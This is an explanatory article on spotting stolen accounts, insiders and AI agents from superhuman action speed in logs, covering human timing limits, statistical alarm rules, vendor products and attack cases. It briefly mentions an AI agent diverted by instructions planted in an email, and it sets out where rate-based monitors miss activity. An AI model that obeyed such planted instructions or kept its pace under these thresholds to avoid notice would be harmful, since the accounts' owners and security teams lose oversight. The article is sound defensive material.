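# Detecting compromised accounts and AI agents by superhuman action speed

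## What does it mean for an account to act faster than a human?

Detection by action speed is a computer security technique in which software reads the log of each account's actions and raises an alarm when they come faster than a person could perform them. Security teams use it to look for stolen accounts, employees who copy company data with scripts and, more recently, AI agents that act through someone else's password or key. It is a form of behavioural analytics, which compares what an account does with what is normal for that account, for similar accounts or for people in general. Vendors also sell behavioural analytics software as UEBA (user and entity behaviour analytics).

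Psychologists have measured the limits of human hands, eyes and attention since the nineteenth century, and an account that goes well beyond them is probably not being operated by hand. It is harder to say where those limits lie in a log that wasn't designed for measuring people, and what a security team can conclude when an account crosses them. A superhuman pace is evidence of automation, but it doesn't show whether the automation is hostile.

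### One account, and who may be using it

Suppose Ruth works in the finance department of a company that rents email, file storage and a payments system from a cloud provider. Her account with the provider is an identity with a name, a set of permissions and a history. To show that the account is hers, she presents credentials by typing a password and confirming the sign-in on her phone. The service then gives her browser a session token, a long string of characters that it accepts in place of the password until the token expires. This saves Ruth from typing her password at every click, but it also means that anyone who holds the token can act as her.

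Each operation, such as a sign-in, a file read or a call to a cloud service, leaves a log event. This is a line that records the time, the account, the operation and usually the network address it came from. An account's action rate is the number of events it produces in a set period, such as a minute. The software raises an alarm when the rate goes above a set value, called the threshold.

Ruth's account is compromised if someone steals her password, key or session and uses it. The account is still genuine, so the thief's actions are logged under her name and carried out with her permissions. In an insider threat, Ruth herself misuses access that the company gave her, for example by copying the customer list a week before she joins a competitor.

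An account, key or token that a company issues to software rather than to a person is a machine identity. One common kind is a service account, such as the one the company's backup program signs in to every night with its own key. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools. The company may issue the agent a machine identity, or Ruth may let it into her own mailbox and folders, in which case the log records its actions as hers. An agent can also become an insider threat, for instance if a stranger plants instructions in an email that divert it from the job Ruth gave it.

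Suppose the log shows that Ruth's account read 400 invoices on a Tuesday. Ruth may have read them herself over a long day, for the auditors. She may have used a script or an AI agent to pull out the totals in a minute. A thief with her session token may have opened them one by one to look for bank details, or run a script that copied all 400 in a minute.

Speed distinguishes a person at a keyboard from a script, but it does not show whether the user is Ruth or the thief. Their scripts run equally fast because both send the same requests to the same server, which answers them at the same pace. Their speeds are also alike when both read patiently by hand. A rule that uses speed alone will therefore flag Ruth's script along with the thief's, and will miss the thief who works by hand.

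*AI Agent Threat Detection*, a guide from the bot-detection company hCaptcha, acknowledges that a high request rate "may be ordinary for an approved integration". It treats the same rate differently when it comes with a new identity, an account recovery and a bulk export. These additional facts concern permission and purpose rather than speed.

### What a person can do at a keyboard

People respond fastest to a signal on a screen when all they have to do is press a button as soon as it appears. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) timed 1,469 New Zealand adults doing this. They used a gaming mouse and measured the screen and mouse delays separately. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after they subtracted the hardware delay. People under 25 averaged about 200. The study did not count a press within 110 milliseconds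 of the signal as a response to it.

That is the time for a reaction that involves no decision. People take more than twice as long when they have to choose among four responses. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* cites averages of 556 and 728 milliseconds from two large studies of middle-aged participants, and notes that differences in computer equipment alone can shift such figures by more than 100 milliseconds. The exact numbers are therefore approximate, but if the server returns an unexpected error and Ruth's account responds with a sensible correction 50 milliseconds later, Ruth did not have time to read the error.

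*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) measured 168,960 volunteers as they each copied 15 English sentences in an online test. They averaged 51.6 words a minute, counting five characters as a word, and the fastest reached 120 or more. The average gap between keystrokes was 239 milliseconds. It was about 120 milliseconds among the fastest tenth, and the lowest average for any participant was roughly 60. Most of the volunteers were young people who had come to a website to test and improve their typing, so the sample may well be faster than the general population. People type more slowly on phones. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues) found an average of 36.2 words a minute among 37,370 volunteers.

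A person can press some pairs of keys less than 60 milliseconds apart, because two fingers can land almost together. Most of the fast typists whom Dhakal and colleagues recorded pressed the next key before releasing the last one in 40 to 70 per cent of their keystrokes. *KeySense* (2026), a study of ten-finger typing on touchscreens, re-analysed the gaps between intentional taps and found a median of about 240 milliseconds, close to the figure for physical keyboards. A small share of the gaps were under 100 milliseconds (confidence interval 0.9 to 3.8 per cent). One very short gap is therefore weak evidence of automation, while a few hundred in a row are much stronger evidence.

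Pointing has its own law. Fitts (1954), in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*, asked sixteen students to tap two metal plates alternately with a stylus, and varied the width of the plates and the distance between them. With plates two inches wide and two inches apart, centre to centre, each movement took 180 milliseconds. With plates a quarter of an inch wide and sixteen inches apart it took 731. Distance costs time, and so does precision. MacKenzie (2018), in *Fitts' Law*, gives the form that researchers now prefer:

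MT = a + b × ID, where ID = log₂(A/W + 1)

MT is the movement time, A the distance to the target and W the target's width. ID is the "index of difficulty", in bits, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to measurements for a particular device. Dividing ID by MT gives a throughput in bits per second, and a review of earlier studies found values between 3.7 and 4.9 for the mouse. A button 100 pixels wide and 700 pixels away has a difficulty of log₂(8), or 3 bits, so Ruth needs roughly 0.6 to 0.8 seconds to reach it. A target only 20 pixels wide and 620 pixels away has a difficulty of 5 bits and takes her roughly 1.0 to 1.4 seconds.

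Better equipment does not make people much faster at pointing. Card, English and Burr (1977), in *Evaluation of Mouse, Rate-Controlled Isometric Joystick, Step Keys, and Text Keys*, concluded that pointing with a mouse was close to the fastest the human arm and eye allow. Touchscreens have since allowed somewhat faster pointing. MacKenzie measured 6.85 bits per second for fingers on a phone, though he notes that the comparison with a mouse is not direct. At that rate the 3-bit movement takes a little over 0.4 seconds, which is still far longer than a script needs.

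### Adding up one short task

Real work is a series of these movements, with pauses for thought. According to Michigan Tech's lecture notes, Card, Moran and Newell published the keystroke-level model in 1980 after timing people at computers. To estimate how long a task takes, the analyst lists every physical and mental step, looks up a standard time for each and adds up the times.

*Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) gives times for the basic actions of using a computer. A typical user, who types about 40 words a minute, takes 0.28 seconds per keystroke, and an expert typist takes 0.12 seconds. Pointing with a mouse takes 1.1 seconds, pressing or releasing its button takes 0.1 seconds, and moving the hand between mouse and keyboard takes 0.4 seconds. A routine mental act, such as remembering a file name or finding an item on the screen, takes 1.2 seconds.

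Let Ruth open a document and save it straight away. Her hand starts on the mouse, and the computer responds instantly.

| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Decide to open the document | 1.2 |
| Find it in the list | 1.2 |
| Point to it | 1.1 |
| Double-click (two presses, two releases) | 0.4 |
| Decide to save | 1.2 |
| Move the hand to the keyboard | 0.4 |
| Press Control and S | 0.56 |
| Total | 6.06 |

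DePaul University's *Constants and Rules for performing a GOMS Keystroke Analysis* uses slightly different values (GOMS is the family of methods that includes the keystroke-level model). They give a total of 6.35 seconds, and the difference is too small to matter here.

A practised person takes six seconds to do the task, but it could be done faster. If we remove all the thinking time, assume Ruth types as fast as an expert, and allow 0.8 seconds for pointing, the bottom of the range Kieras gives, the total drops to 1.84 seconds, which is nearer the minimum. If she could keep that up, she would get through about 32 documents a minute, compared with ten at the ordinary pace. Neither figure includes time for reading, because the mental steps in the model cover only routine thinking.

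People take much longer to complete a task than the movements alone require. In Kieras's example, the movements for dragging a file to the trash take 3.5 seconds, but an experienced user takes 5.9 seconds and a beginner who checks every step takes 12.6. This gap matters when setting an alarm based on human limits. If the company sets its threshold at the physical limit of 32 documents a minute, it will flag almost no one who opens files by hand, but it will also miss a script that opens 20 a minute, even though no one reads invoices at that pace. If the company sets the threshold at ten a minute, it will catch the script but will occasionally flag Ruth too when she is in a hurry.

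### Why a log does not count human acts

All of these figures describe actions, such as pressing a key, reaching a target or opening a document. A log records events, and the number of events per action varies.

Suppose Ruth selects the folder with the 400 invoices and clicks "download folder". This single act takes her about three seconds. If the storage service writes one event per file, the log will show 400 file reads, perhaps within a second or two, depending on the server and the network. In general, if an act takes t seconds and produces k events, an account used by an ordinary person can reach k/t events per second. Ruth averages 133 events per second when she downloads the folder, which is 800 times her rate when she opens documents one at a time and produces one event every six seconds.

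Programs also act in a user's name while she does nothing. Her mail program checks for new messages, and her word processor saves drafts regularly. When she opens her laptop after a two-week holiday, the synchronisation program fetches every file her colleagues changed while she was away, and the log fills with hundreds of reads before she has touched a key. These events are automated, so an alarm that reports automation is correct, but nobody needed to know about them.

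A lot of activity can also produce few events. An hour spent reading a contract may leave one event, as may a single request to export a whole mailbox, which can take more data than a thousand file reads. An account with a low action rate may therefore still have taken a lot of data.

A server normally records when it handles a request, not when the user acted, and a laptop that has been offline may send a morning's events in one burst. Some logs keep time only to the second, so an analyst cannot distinguish a gap of 60 milliseconds from one of 600. The fine limits on reactions and keystrokes are therefore useful mainly where software can observe the keystrokes themselves. Dhakal and colleagues did this with a script in the web page, and even then expected a precision of only 10 to 15 milliseconds. An analyst who has only server logs must use the coarser limits, based on the seconds that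 whole tasks take.

Typed commands fall in between. An administrator takes about nine seconds to type a 40-character command at the average speed in that study, and four seconds at 120 words a minute. Nobody could type ten different commands of that length in a second. But the administrator may have pasted them in as a block or run a small script that contained them, which is normal practice.

Fast sequences are most informative when each step depends on the result of the one before. A folder download can't produce such a sequence because its list of files is fixed when the user clicks. Suppose Ruth's account searches for "payroll", opens a document from the results and tries to sign in to a server named in that document, all within two seconds. Ruth could not have read the results and chosen each step that quickly, and her synchronisation program doesn't choose its steps this way. The actions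 could still come from an AI agent that she asked to do this.

### Pace, parallel work, endurance and distance

The comparison so far has been between consecutive steps, but an account can stay within human limits at every step and still do what no person could.

One way an account can act faster than a human is by doing many things at once. Ruth has one pointer and one stream of attention, but a program can open fifty sessions under her name and perform one action every ten seconds in each. Together the sessions produce five actions a second. Each session's pace is easy for a person to match, so software that only measures the gap between actions within a session won't flag it. Detecting this activity requires counting actions across all of the account's sessions. The average number of tasks in progress equals the rate at which they start multiplied by the average time each one lasts. If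 an account starts two documents a second and keeps each open for 30 seconds, it has 60 open at any moment. Some overlap is innocent, since Ruth's phone can collect mail while she types on her laptop.

An account can also exceed human limits by continuing for longer than a person could. One action every 20 seconds is slow enough for a person, but an account that keeps up that rate for three days performs 12,960 actions without a break for sleep. The laboratory figures for human speed cover only short bursts. Fitts had his students tap for 15 seconds at a time and then rest for 55, and MacKenzie treats each unbroken sequence of movements separately because people stop between them to stretch or drink tea. Activity with no nightly break is therefore a sign of automation even at a low rate, provided that the analyst has first excluded background programs and accounts that several people share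 across shifts.

The last test has nothing to do with hands. If Ruth's account signs in from London at 9:00 and from Singapore at 10:30, London time, she would have had to cover about 10,850 kilometres in an hour and a half. Security teams call this "impossible travel", and the calculation is distance over time:

v = d / (t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the times of the two sign-ins, and d is the shortest distance between the two places over the surface of the earth. With latitudes φ₁ and φ₂, longitudes λ₁ and λ₂ and an earth radius R of 6,371 kilometres, that distance is

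d = 2R × arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) )

For Ruth, v is about 7,200 kilometres an hour. An airliner flies at around 900, so a limit somewhat above 900 allows any real journey.

The distance d is the least reliable part of the formula, because the service usually has to estimate Ruth's location from the network address her request came from. A phone company may send her traffic through a gateway in another city, and a VPN, a service that relays a connection through a computer elsewhere, may make her appear to be in another country. If each location can be wrong by up to e kilometres, the lowest speed that fits the evidence is (d − 2e) / (t₂ − t₁), or zero where that is negative. The error matters most over short intervals. If Ruth's phone and laptop are on the same desk, but the lookup places them 60 kilometres apart and they sign in two minutes apart,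 the uncorrected formula gives 1,800 kilometres an hour. With an error of 50 kilometres on each location, the corrected formula gives zero.

Impossible travel suggests that Ruth's credentials are in use in two places at once, or that her traffic is being routed through another location. It also differs from the tests of pace, parallel work and endurance in that it isn't evidence of automation. A thief in Singapore who types slowly will trigger it, while a script on Ruth's own laptop that copies 400 files a minute will not. Use in two places can also be legitimate. If Ruth gives an AI agent access to her mailbox and the agent runs in a data centre in Virginia, her account will be active in London and Virginia within the same minute, with her consent.

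## How does a behavioural engine turn a log into an alarm?

Computers kept logs for billing long before anyone searched the logs for intruders. James P. Anderson Co.'s *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) was an early plan for doing so, written for an unnamed client. The client's staff already produced weekly or monthly reports from these logs, mainly to find people who had opened files without permission. The consultancy argued that the same data could reveal use that was "authorized but excessive", such as an employee transferring far more records than the job required.

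In the report, a "masquerader" is someone who signs in with another person's name and password. The intruder's activity adds to the owner's, so the account should show unusual hours, frequency or volume of use. An employee who misuses his own access is harder to detect because there may be no extra activity. James P. Anderson Co. conceded that statistical methods were unlikely to detect someone who took two extra records. An intruder who controls the machine can stop it from writing the log.

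Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at SRI International, turned this approach into a general model in 1987. Her system keeps a profile of each user's past behaviour, compares new events with the profile and then updates it. Speed detection is still based on two of her measurements. An event counter counts events of one kind in a given period, and an interval timer measures the time between two related events.

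The research firm Gartner gave the commercial products their current name, "user and entity behaviour analytics", in 2015. *Insider Threat Identified as a Use Case for Behavior Analytics*, a press release from the vendor ObserveIT, dates Gartner's market guide to 22 September of that year. Companies had been selling "user behaviour analytics", and according to Rapid7's *What is User and Entity Behavior Analytics?*, Gartner added "entity" to cover servers, applications and network devices as well as people. *Market Guide for User and Entity Behavior Analytics* (Sadowski, Litan and colleagues, 2018) reports that by then only a few vendors sold the technique alone, and many older security products included it.

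### From events to a count

The engine, as the part of the software that does the comparing is usually called, first has to identify whose events it is counting. Ruth may appear as an email address in one log, an employee number in another and a string of random characters in a third. If the engine doesn't link these identifiers, her activity looks like three quiet accounts. If it identifies people by network address instead, everyone in her office may look like one very busy account.

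With AI agents, attribution depends on how the agent signs in. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent Id* (2026) explains that Entra, Microsoft's identity service, logs agents with their own identity in the same format as other applications, so security teams can monitor them in a similar way. If an agent works through Ruth's session instead, its events are added to her count.

The engine then groups events into sessions. James P. Anderson Co. chose the session as the natural unit of computer use because it had a clear beginning and end. People rarely sign out of cloud services, so the engine needs a rule for when a session ends, such as 30 minutes without an event. An agent that never pauses for that long will produce a single session lasting weeks. The total number of events in such a session means little, so the engine has to analyse shorter stretches of it.

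It does this with a sliding window, which counts the events in the most recent w minutes:

N(t) = the number of events later than t − w and no later than t

Suppose the window is one minute and Ruth's account reads 20 files, ten just before 10:00 and ten just after. An engine that counts by clock minute records ten in each minute, while a window that moves forward with every event will eventually contain all 20. An engine also needs several windows of different lengths. If an account reads 400 invoices evenly over an eight-hour day, it reads less than one a minute, so a one-minute window shows nothing unusual, while a one-day window shows all 400.

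Microsoft's *Common Defender for Cloud Apps threat protection policies* describes such rules in a current product. To detect mass downloads, the customer selects the relevant download events, excludes network addresses in Microsoft's Azure cloud to filter out device activity with nobody at the keyboard, and chooses a response. Another rule detects repeated password changes by administrators. The customer sets its minimum number of actions and its timeframe, and Microsoft does not recommend a value for either.

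### A fixed limit

The simplest comparison raises an alarm when N(t) reaches a fixed number. It is easy to understand, and it works from an account's first minute because it needs no history. But people's jobs differ, so a limit that suits Ruth may flag a data analyst every day and still miss a thief who reads far more files than usual through the account of someone who rarely opens any.

Even for one user, a limit well above the average can produce a surprising number of false alarms. Suppose a user averages 4 file reads a minute and the limit is 12. The standard first model for counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate λ. The probability of exactly k events in a minute is

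P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

With λ = 4, the probability of a count of 12 or more in a given minute is about 0.0009. Over a working day of 480 minutes, the user therefore triggers about 0.44 alarms, and a company with 1,000 such users gets about 440 a day without any intruder. This calculation uses clock minutes. A sliding window also catches bursts that cross from one minute to the next, which raises the figure to roughly 2.5 separate alarms per user per day.

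Real activity comes in bursts, which makes the problem worse. The table compares three companies with 1,000 users each, again counting by clock minutes. Every user averages 4 reads a minute, but in two of the companies the pace varies.

| Pattern of work | Alarms per day, limit 12 | Alarms per day, limit 17 |
|---|---|---|
| A constant rate of 4 | 440 | 0.5 |
| Half the minutes at a rate of 2, half at 6 | 4,800 | 42 |
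| Five minutes in six at a rate of 2, one in six at 14 | 59,000 | 19,500 |

A security team that trusted the Poisson model would raise the limit to 17 and expect one alarm every two days. It would get 42 a day if its users' pace varied mildly, and thousands a day if they worked in bursts. The average rate is the same in all three cases, so the team can't use it to determine which one applies.

People's timing in other settings is closer to the bursty cases. Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues found in *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* that the gaps between people's messages followed a power law, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. A Twitter study quoted in Discover found a power-law tail for individual users and a different pattern for automated accounts. Neither study measured file reads, but folder downloads also cause bursts in file logs. A team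 can avoid the Poisson assumption by running a proposed limit over a month of its own logs and counting the alarms.

### The account's own history

A personal baseline replaces the common limit with a comparison against the account's past. The usual measure is the z-score:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the new count, μ is the average of past counts, and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they vary. Suppose Ruth's daily file reads over ten days were 38, 42, 35, 45, 40, 41, 37, 43, 39 and 40. The average is 40 and the standard deviation is 2.9, so a day with 60 reads has a z-score of 6.8.

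Sixty files in a day is very unusual for Ruth, but it isn't superhuman. A personal baseline detects a change in behaviour, so it can catch a thief who works by hand at a modest pace. It can also flag Ruth when she takes over a colleague's work. An alarm from this test is therefore evidence of automation only if the rate is also beyond what a person could manage.

Dividing by σ adjusts for how erratic each user is. James P. Anderson Co. illustrated the need for this by comparing five users' sign-ins, hour by hour, on two days about 20 days apart. Summing the squared differences gave the users scores of 0, 8, 107, 11 and 41. Those who scored 107 and 41 would probably have appeared in an exception report, though they may simply have kept irregular hours. A z-score makes more allowance for such users, which also makes an intruder in their accounts harder to detect.

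In its main test, the consultancy's prototype program reported any session more than 2.58 standard deviations from the average. The report says that this puts a session "in the five percent range", but for data on a bell curve the figure is about one per cent, and five per cent corresponds to 1.96 standard deviations. The number of tests matters more than this difference. If the engine checks five independent measures at one per cent each, it will flag 4.9 per cent of ordinary sessions (1 − 0.99⁵).

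A single extreme day can also spoil the baseline. Suppose Ruth downloaded the invoice folder on the tenth day, so that the last figure is 400 instead of 40. The average rises to 76 and the standard deviation to 114. If a thief then reads 300 files in a day, the z-score is only 2.0 and the engine raises no alarm. A version based on medians avoids this:

z* = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the past counts from their own median. The constant 0.6745 makes the result comparable to an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. Even with the 400 included, Ruth's median is 40.5 and her MAD is 2.5, so a day with 300 reads scores 70. The method fails if an account does nothing on most days, because its MAD is then zero and the formula divides by zero, so the engine has to set a minimum MAD.

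Robust statistics resist occasional outliers but not a steady change in the data, so an intruder who raises the rate gradually can shift either baseline.

Microsoft's *Create Defender for Cloud Apps anomaly detection policies* describes commercial software that compares each session with a baseline of activity from the past month. It raises alarms for, among other things, unusual numbers of file downloads in one session. In June 2025 Microsoft began moving these rules to a model that changes its detection logic automatically. Customers don't have to tune this model, but they can't calculate in advance when it will raise an alarm, as they could with a fixed limit.

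### Similar accounts

Some changes affect a whole department. Suppose Ruth reads 250 invoices in a day at the end of the quarter. Her personal score is 57 by the median formula, high enough to raise an alarm. Five colleagues in the same job read 200, 220, 240, 260 and 280. If the engine uses their median of 240 and MAD of 20 instead, Ruth scores 0.3.

Varonis (2015) quoted Gartner's advice to prefer products that profile users together with their peer groups and devices. Proofpoint's *Anomaly Detection* describes a broader comparison, with one median for the user and another for everybody in the customer's organisation. Using the whole organisation gives a more stable figure but includes people whose work has nothing in common with Ruth's.

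Peer groups work poorly for people with unusual jobs, and job titles can be misleading. Peer comparison can also hide an attack. If the engine cancels Ruth's alarm because her colleagues are busy, a thief who reads 250 invoices through her account that day also goes undetected. And if the company gives the whole finance department an AI agent, the group's median will rise to machine speed. The median will still describe the department accurately, but comparing accounts with it will be useless for finding automation.

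### Evidence that builds up

A script that reads eight files every minute never reaches a limit of 12 a minute. A sequential test can catch it by adding up small excesses over time. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version during the Second World War so that factory inspectors could stop testing a batch as soon as the evidence was strong enough.

Wald's test compares two explanations. Suppose Ruth's normal rate λ₀ is 4 reads a minute and the suspicious rate λ₁ is 8. Under the Poisson model, a minute with x reads changes the running score by

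x × ln(λ₁/λ₀) − (λ₁ − λ₀), which here is 0.693x − 4

A minute with eight reads adds about 1.5 to the score, and a minute with four subtracts about 1.2. The team chooses α, the acceptable chance of a false alarm, and β, the acceptable chance of a missed detection. The engine raises an alarm when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and classifies the activity as normal when the score falls to ln(β/(1 − α)). With α = 0.001 and β = 0.01, these limits are 6.9 and −4.6, and the script triggers an alarm in its fifth minute.

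However, the false alarm rate applies to each test, and the engine has to start a new test whenever it reaches a decision. Each test of a normal user takes four or five minutes, so the engine runs about 100 tests per user in a working day. At a false alarm chance of 0.001 per test, 1,000 users would trigger up to about 100 false alarms a day, even if their activity fits the Poisson model.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is simpler and doesn't need restarting after every normal result. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for monitoring factory production:

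S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Each minute, the engine adds the new count x(t) to a running total S and subtracts an allowance k, but never lets S fall below zero. It raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. With k = 6 and h = 10, eight reads a minute increase S by two each minute and trigger an alarm after five minutes. A script that makes five reads a minute never triggers one, because S stays at zero.

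Bursts and long innocent tasks cause false alarms in both tests. Ruth could open eight files a minute by hand for five minutes while looking for one document. A sequential test is good at detecting a lasting change in an account's pace, but a person could still be responsible for a pace of eight files a minute.

### Regularity rather than speed

A detector can also catch slow automation if its timing is too regular. Gianvecchio and colleagues collected 1,440 hours of conversation from Yahoo! chat rooms in 2007, when many accounts were programs that posted spam. They read the logs and labelled the accounts. Some programs posted at intervals of roughly 40, 105 or 160 seconds. A person could post that slowly, but not with such consistent gaps.

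The researchers measured how predictable the gaps were with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of gaps that fall into range i, and the result is in bits. A program that always waits 40 seconds has an entropy of zero. One of the random timers in the study chose among 40, 64 and 88 seconds, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits if each is equally likely. Someone whose gaps spread evenly over 16 ranges has an entropy of 4 bits.

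This formula ignores order. A program that waits 10 seconds, then 60, then 10, then 60 has an entropy of one bit, but anyone who knows the last gap can predict the next. Conditional entropy measures the uncertainty that is left once the earlier gaps are known:

H(Xₘ | X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁) = H(X₁, …, Xₘ) − H(X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁)

For the alternating program it is zero. But in a short log, almost every long sequence occurs only once, which makes even random behaviour look predictable. Gianvecchio and colleagues therefore used a corrected version, which multiplies the share of sequences that occur only once by the ordinary entropy and adds the result to the original measure.

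The researchers set the threshold so that about one per cent of people in the training data would fall below it. On new data, the entropy of the gaps identified all 172 samples from programs with regular timers and all 177 from programs with random ones. It identified only 1 of 30 samples from programs that replied to other people's messages, and the corrected conditional entropy identified 4, because these programs took their timing from the people who triggered them. The researchers caught all 30 by applying the corrected conditional entropy to message lengths instead, since the programs built their messages from templates. All the tests together misclassified 17 of 1,713 human samples.

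Timing alone was therefore excellent at detecting a program that posted on its own timer, but almost useless against one that waited for a person. It was also slow, because each sample contained 100 messages, which take over an hour to collect from a program that posts every 40 seconds.

Another test of regularity checks when actions fall within the minute. People don't normally watch the second hand, so their actions should spread fairly evenly over the 60 seconds, while a scheduled script often starts on the minute. To test this, divide the minute into 12 parts of five seconds and calculate

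χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

O is the number of actions observed in each part, and E is the number expected. With 120 actions, E is 10. If all 120 fall in the first five seconds, χ² is 1,320. If actions were equally likely to fall in any part, χ² would exceed 31 in only one in a thousand samples. A value very close to zero is also suspicious, because a program that acts every five seconds would put exactly ten actions in every part, which rarely happens by chance.

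Ruth's mail program will fail these tests if it checks for messages on a timer, as will any nightly backup.

### From scores to a response

An engine that runs many comparisons needs to combine the results. One established way is to average the squares of the individual scores:

T² = (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²) / n

Squaring gives extra weight to large deviations, but the scores are often not independent. Suppose an engine measures files read, bytes transferred, requests sent, sign-in time and location. If only the number of files is unusual, with a score of 4, T² is 3.2. But when Ruth downloads a folder, that one action raises files, bytes and requests together. If each scores 4, T² is 9.6, three times as high.

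Combining different kinds of evidence avoids some of this double counting. Microsoft groups its more than 30 risk indicators into categories that include activity rate, location, failed sign-ins and device type. The order of events can also help. Microsoft advises investigators that a suspicious alert followed by an unusual file download often indicates an attempt to steal data. Detection rules can also be applied to the alarms themselves. The website detection.fyi lists one that fires when a user triggers more than two Entra alerts in a short time. Another looks for an alert followed by an attempt to register a new device, which would give an intruder a way back into the account.

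In the last step, the engine responds to a score that is too high. It can notify an analyst, ask the user to sign in again or block the account. In Microsoft's protection for AI agents, for example, a rule called "Sign-in spike" compares an agent's sign-ins with its usual frequency. Microsoft says that a rise may mean an attacker is using automation, but agents are already automated, so the rule makes more sense as a test for change. The result contributes to the agent's risk level, and the customer can set an access policy that blocks agents at high risk.

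Such a policy can block legitimate agents, because they sometimes behave unusually. Suppose Ruth's agent normally handles ten invoices a day and she asks it to check a whole year's in an evening. If it signs in separately for each one, it may cause the spike in sign-ins that the rule is designed to detect. Microsoft describes the policy's effect on users as low, because it blocks only agents that behave anomalously and leaves "legitimate agents" unaffected, but Microsoft's report on risky agents has a "Confirm safe" button for marking false positives.

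Microsoft's *Cloud discovery anomaly detection policy* describes a similar rule, which compared each cloud application's downloads, uploads, transactions and user numbers with their past levels and raised alarms for the most extreme increases. Microsoft decided to retire the rule in 2024 because it produced a high rate of false positives. Most changes in an application's traffic have innocent causes, and attacks are rare.

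### New accounts and late logs

A baseline needs history, which a new account doesn't have. Microsoft uses an initial learning period of seven days, during which some alarms are inactive. Proofpoint asks for at least 30 days. Egnyte's *Unusual Access* requires 60 days of history for the user and 90 days of activity in the place where the files are stored. Egnyte says this wait prevents a large number of false alarms.

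The statistics support a long learning period. With plenty of bell-shaped data, a threshold of 2.58 standard deviations flags one per cent of normal days. If the engine has only five working days to learn from, its estimates of the average and spread are so uncertain that it needs a threshold of about 5.0 for the same false alarm rate. With 20 working days, it needs about 2.9. A vendor with a short learning period therefore has to accept more false alarms at first or miss more intrusions.

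James P. Anderson Co.'s prototype checked new users only against the fixed limits and notified the security officer that it had created a new record. To save storage, it also deleted any record it hadn't updated for fifteen days, so it treated someone returning from three weeks off as a new user. A modern engine can use a peer group's baseline until a user has enough history. But a company may create an AI agent for one task and delete it an hour later. Such an agent never builds up its own history, so the engine can compare it only with similar agents or with a fixed limit.

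Logs also take time to arrive. The 1980 prototype ran once a day, when the accounting files were ready. Microsoft warns that data from connected cloud services may take several hours to become available. All of its current detections for risky agents are "offline", meaning the software calculates them after the sign-in rather than during it. A script that copies 400 files a minute can copy 72,000 in three hours. An alarm raised then may help investigators find the cause, but it can't prevent the loss.

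Late delivery also creates false bursts if the engine counts events by arrival time, so it has to count by each event's timestamp and revise earlier windows when old events come in. A limit inside the storage service avoids the delay, because the service can count requests as it receives them and refuse any over the limit. But the service has no information about what Ruth's account is doing elsewhere.

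## How well does speed reveal stolen accounts and insiders?

Some account thieves use scripts, which a speed rule could detect, but others work at an ordinary human pace. Two detectors that did well in large tests do not measure speed. There is less evidence on insiders, and much of it comes from simulated attacks.

### Thieves who work by hand

*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) studied criminals who manually hijacked Google accounts between 2011 and 2014. These cases were rare, at about nine a day per million active users. To see how quickly hijackers used stolen passwords, the researchers entered 200 decoy credentials into phishing pages, which imitate real sign-in pages to collect passwords. Hijackers tried 20 per cent of the decoys within 30 minutes and 50 per cent within seven hours.

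After signing in, hijackers took three minutes on average to decide whether an account was worth exploiting. They searched the mailbox for phrases such as "wire transfer" and "bank", and looked through the contacts. If the account seemed promising, they spent another 15 to 20 minutes on it, usually preparing an email that asked the owner's friends for money. Owners also search their mailboxes, read old messages and write to friends, at much the same pace.

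Counting emails would have revealed little, because the accounts in the sample sent only 25 per cent more messages on the day of the break-in than on the day before, an increase that might have been mistaken for a busy day. But the number of distinct recipients rose by 630 per cent, to about seven times its previous level.

The tests for parallel work and endurance would have done no better. Hijackers tried fewer than ten accounts a day from each network address, on average. The researchers also watched five hijackers for a short time. All five started at about the same hour each day, stopped for an hour at lunch and did little at weekends.

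Bursztein and colleagues do not report what share of these hijackers Google's software caught. They regard analysing behaviour inside the account as a last resort, because by then the intruder has already seen the owner's mail and contacts. They preferred to stop intruders at sign-in, by scoring how unusual each attempt was and asking for more proof of identity if the score was high.

Manual hijacking was orders of magnitude rarer than automated hijacking, but it did more harm to each victim. Google (2013) described one gang that tried to sign in to more than 100 accounts a second. Even an attack on that scale can be invisible in a single account's log. Another attacker tried a million different accounts every day for weeks, or about 12 attempts a second across the whole service, but perhaps only one a day per account. To detect the speed of such an attack, the engine has to count attempts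 by network address or across all accounts.

### Scripts behind a stolen password

In May 2026, Microsoft described an intrusion in which attackers it calls Storm-2949 combined human persuasion with automated copying. They most likely started a password reset in an employee's name and then persuaded the employee to approve the confirmation prompts, for instance by posing as IT support. They removed the employee's phone from the account and registered their own. None of these steps required superhuman speed. The attackers did this to several people, including IT staff and senior managers.

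The attackers then used a Python script to list the company's users and applications. A second script downloaded large amounts of data from cloud storage over several days. A speed rule would have had the best chance of catching the attackers at these stages, although Microsoft gives no request rates for either script.

Other steps were harder to classify. In one, the attackers used the ordinary OneDrive web page to download thousands of files in a single action. As with Ruth's invoice folder, one click may have produced all the log events. In another, they changed the access settings of a key vault, a store for passwords and keys, and read dozens of secrets from it within four minutes. Three dozen would be one every 6.7 seconds, which someone clicking through a list could manage, so the pace doesn't show whether a person or a program read them. Those four minutes were probably the most damaging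 of the intrusion, because the secrets appear to have opened the company's main web application.

Microsoft's security software raised multiple alerts during the attack, and analysts used them to reconstruct it. Microsoft doesn't say that the scripts' speed triggered any of the alerts. This is also a vendor's account of a single case, so it can't show how often thieves use scripts or how often a speed rule catches them.

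### Two detectors that do not measure speed

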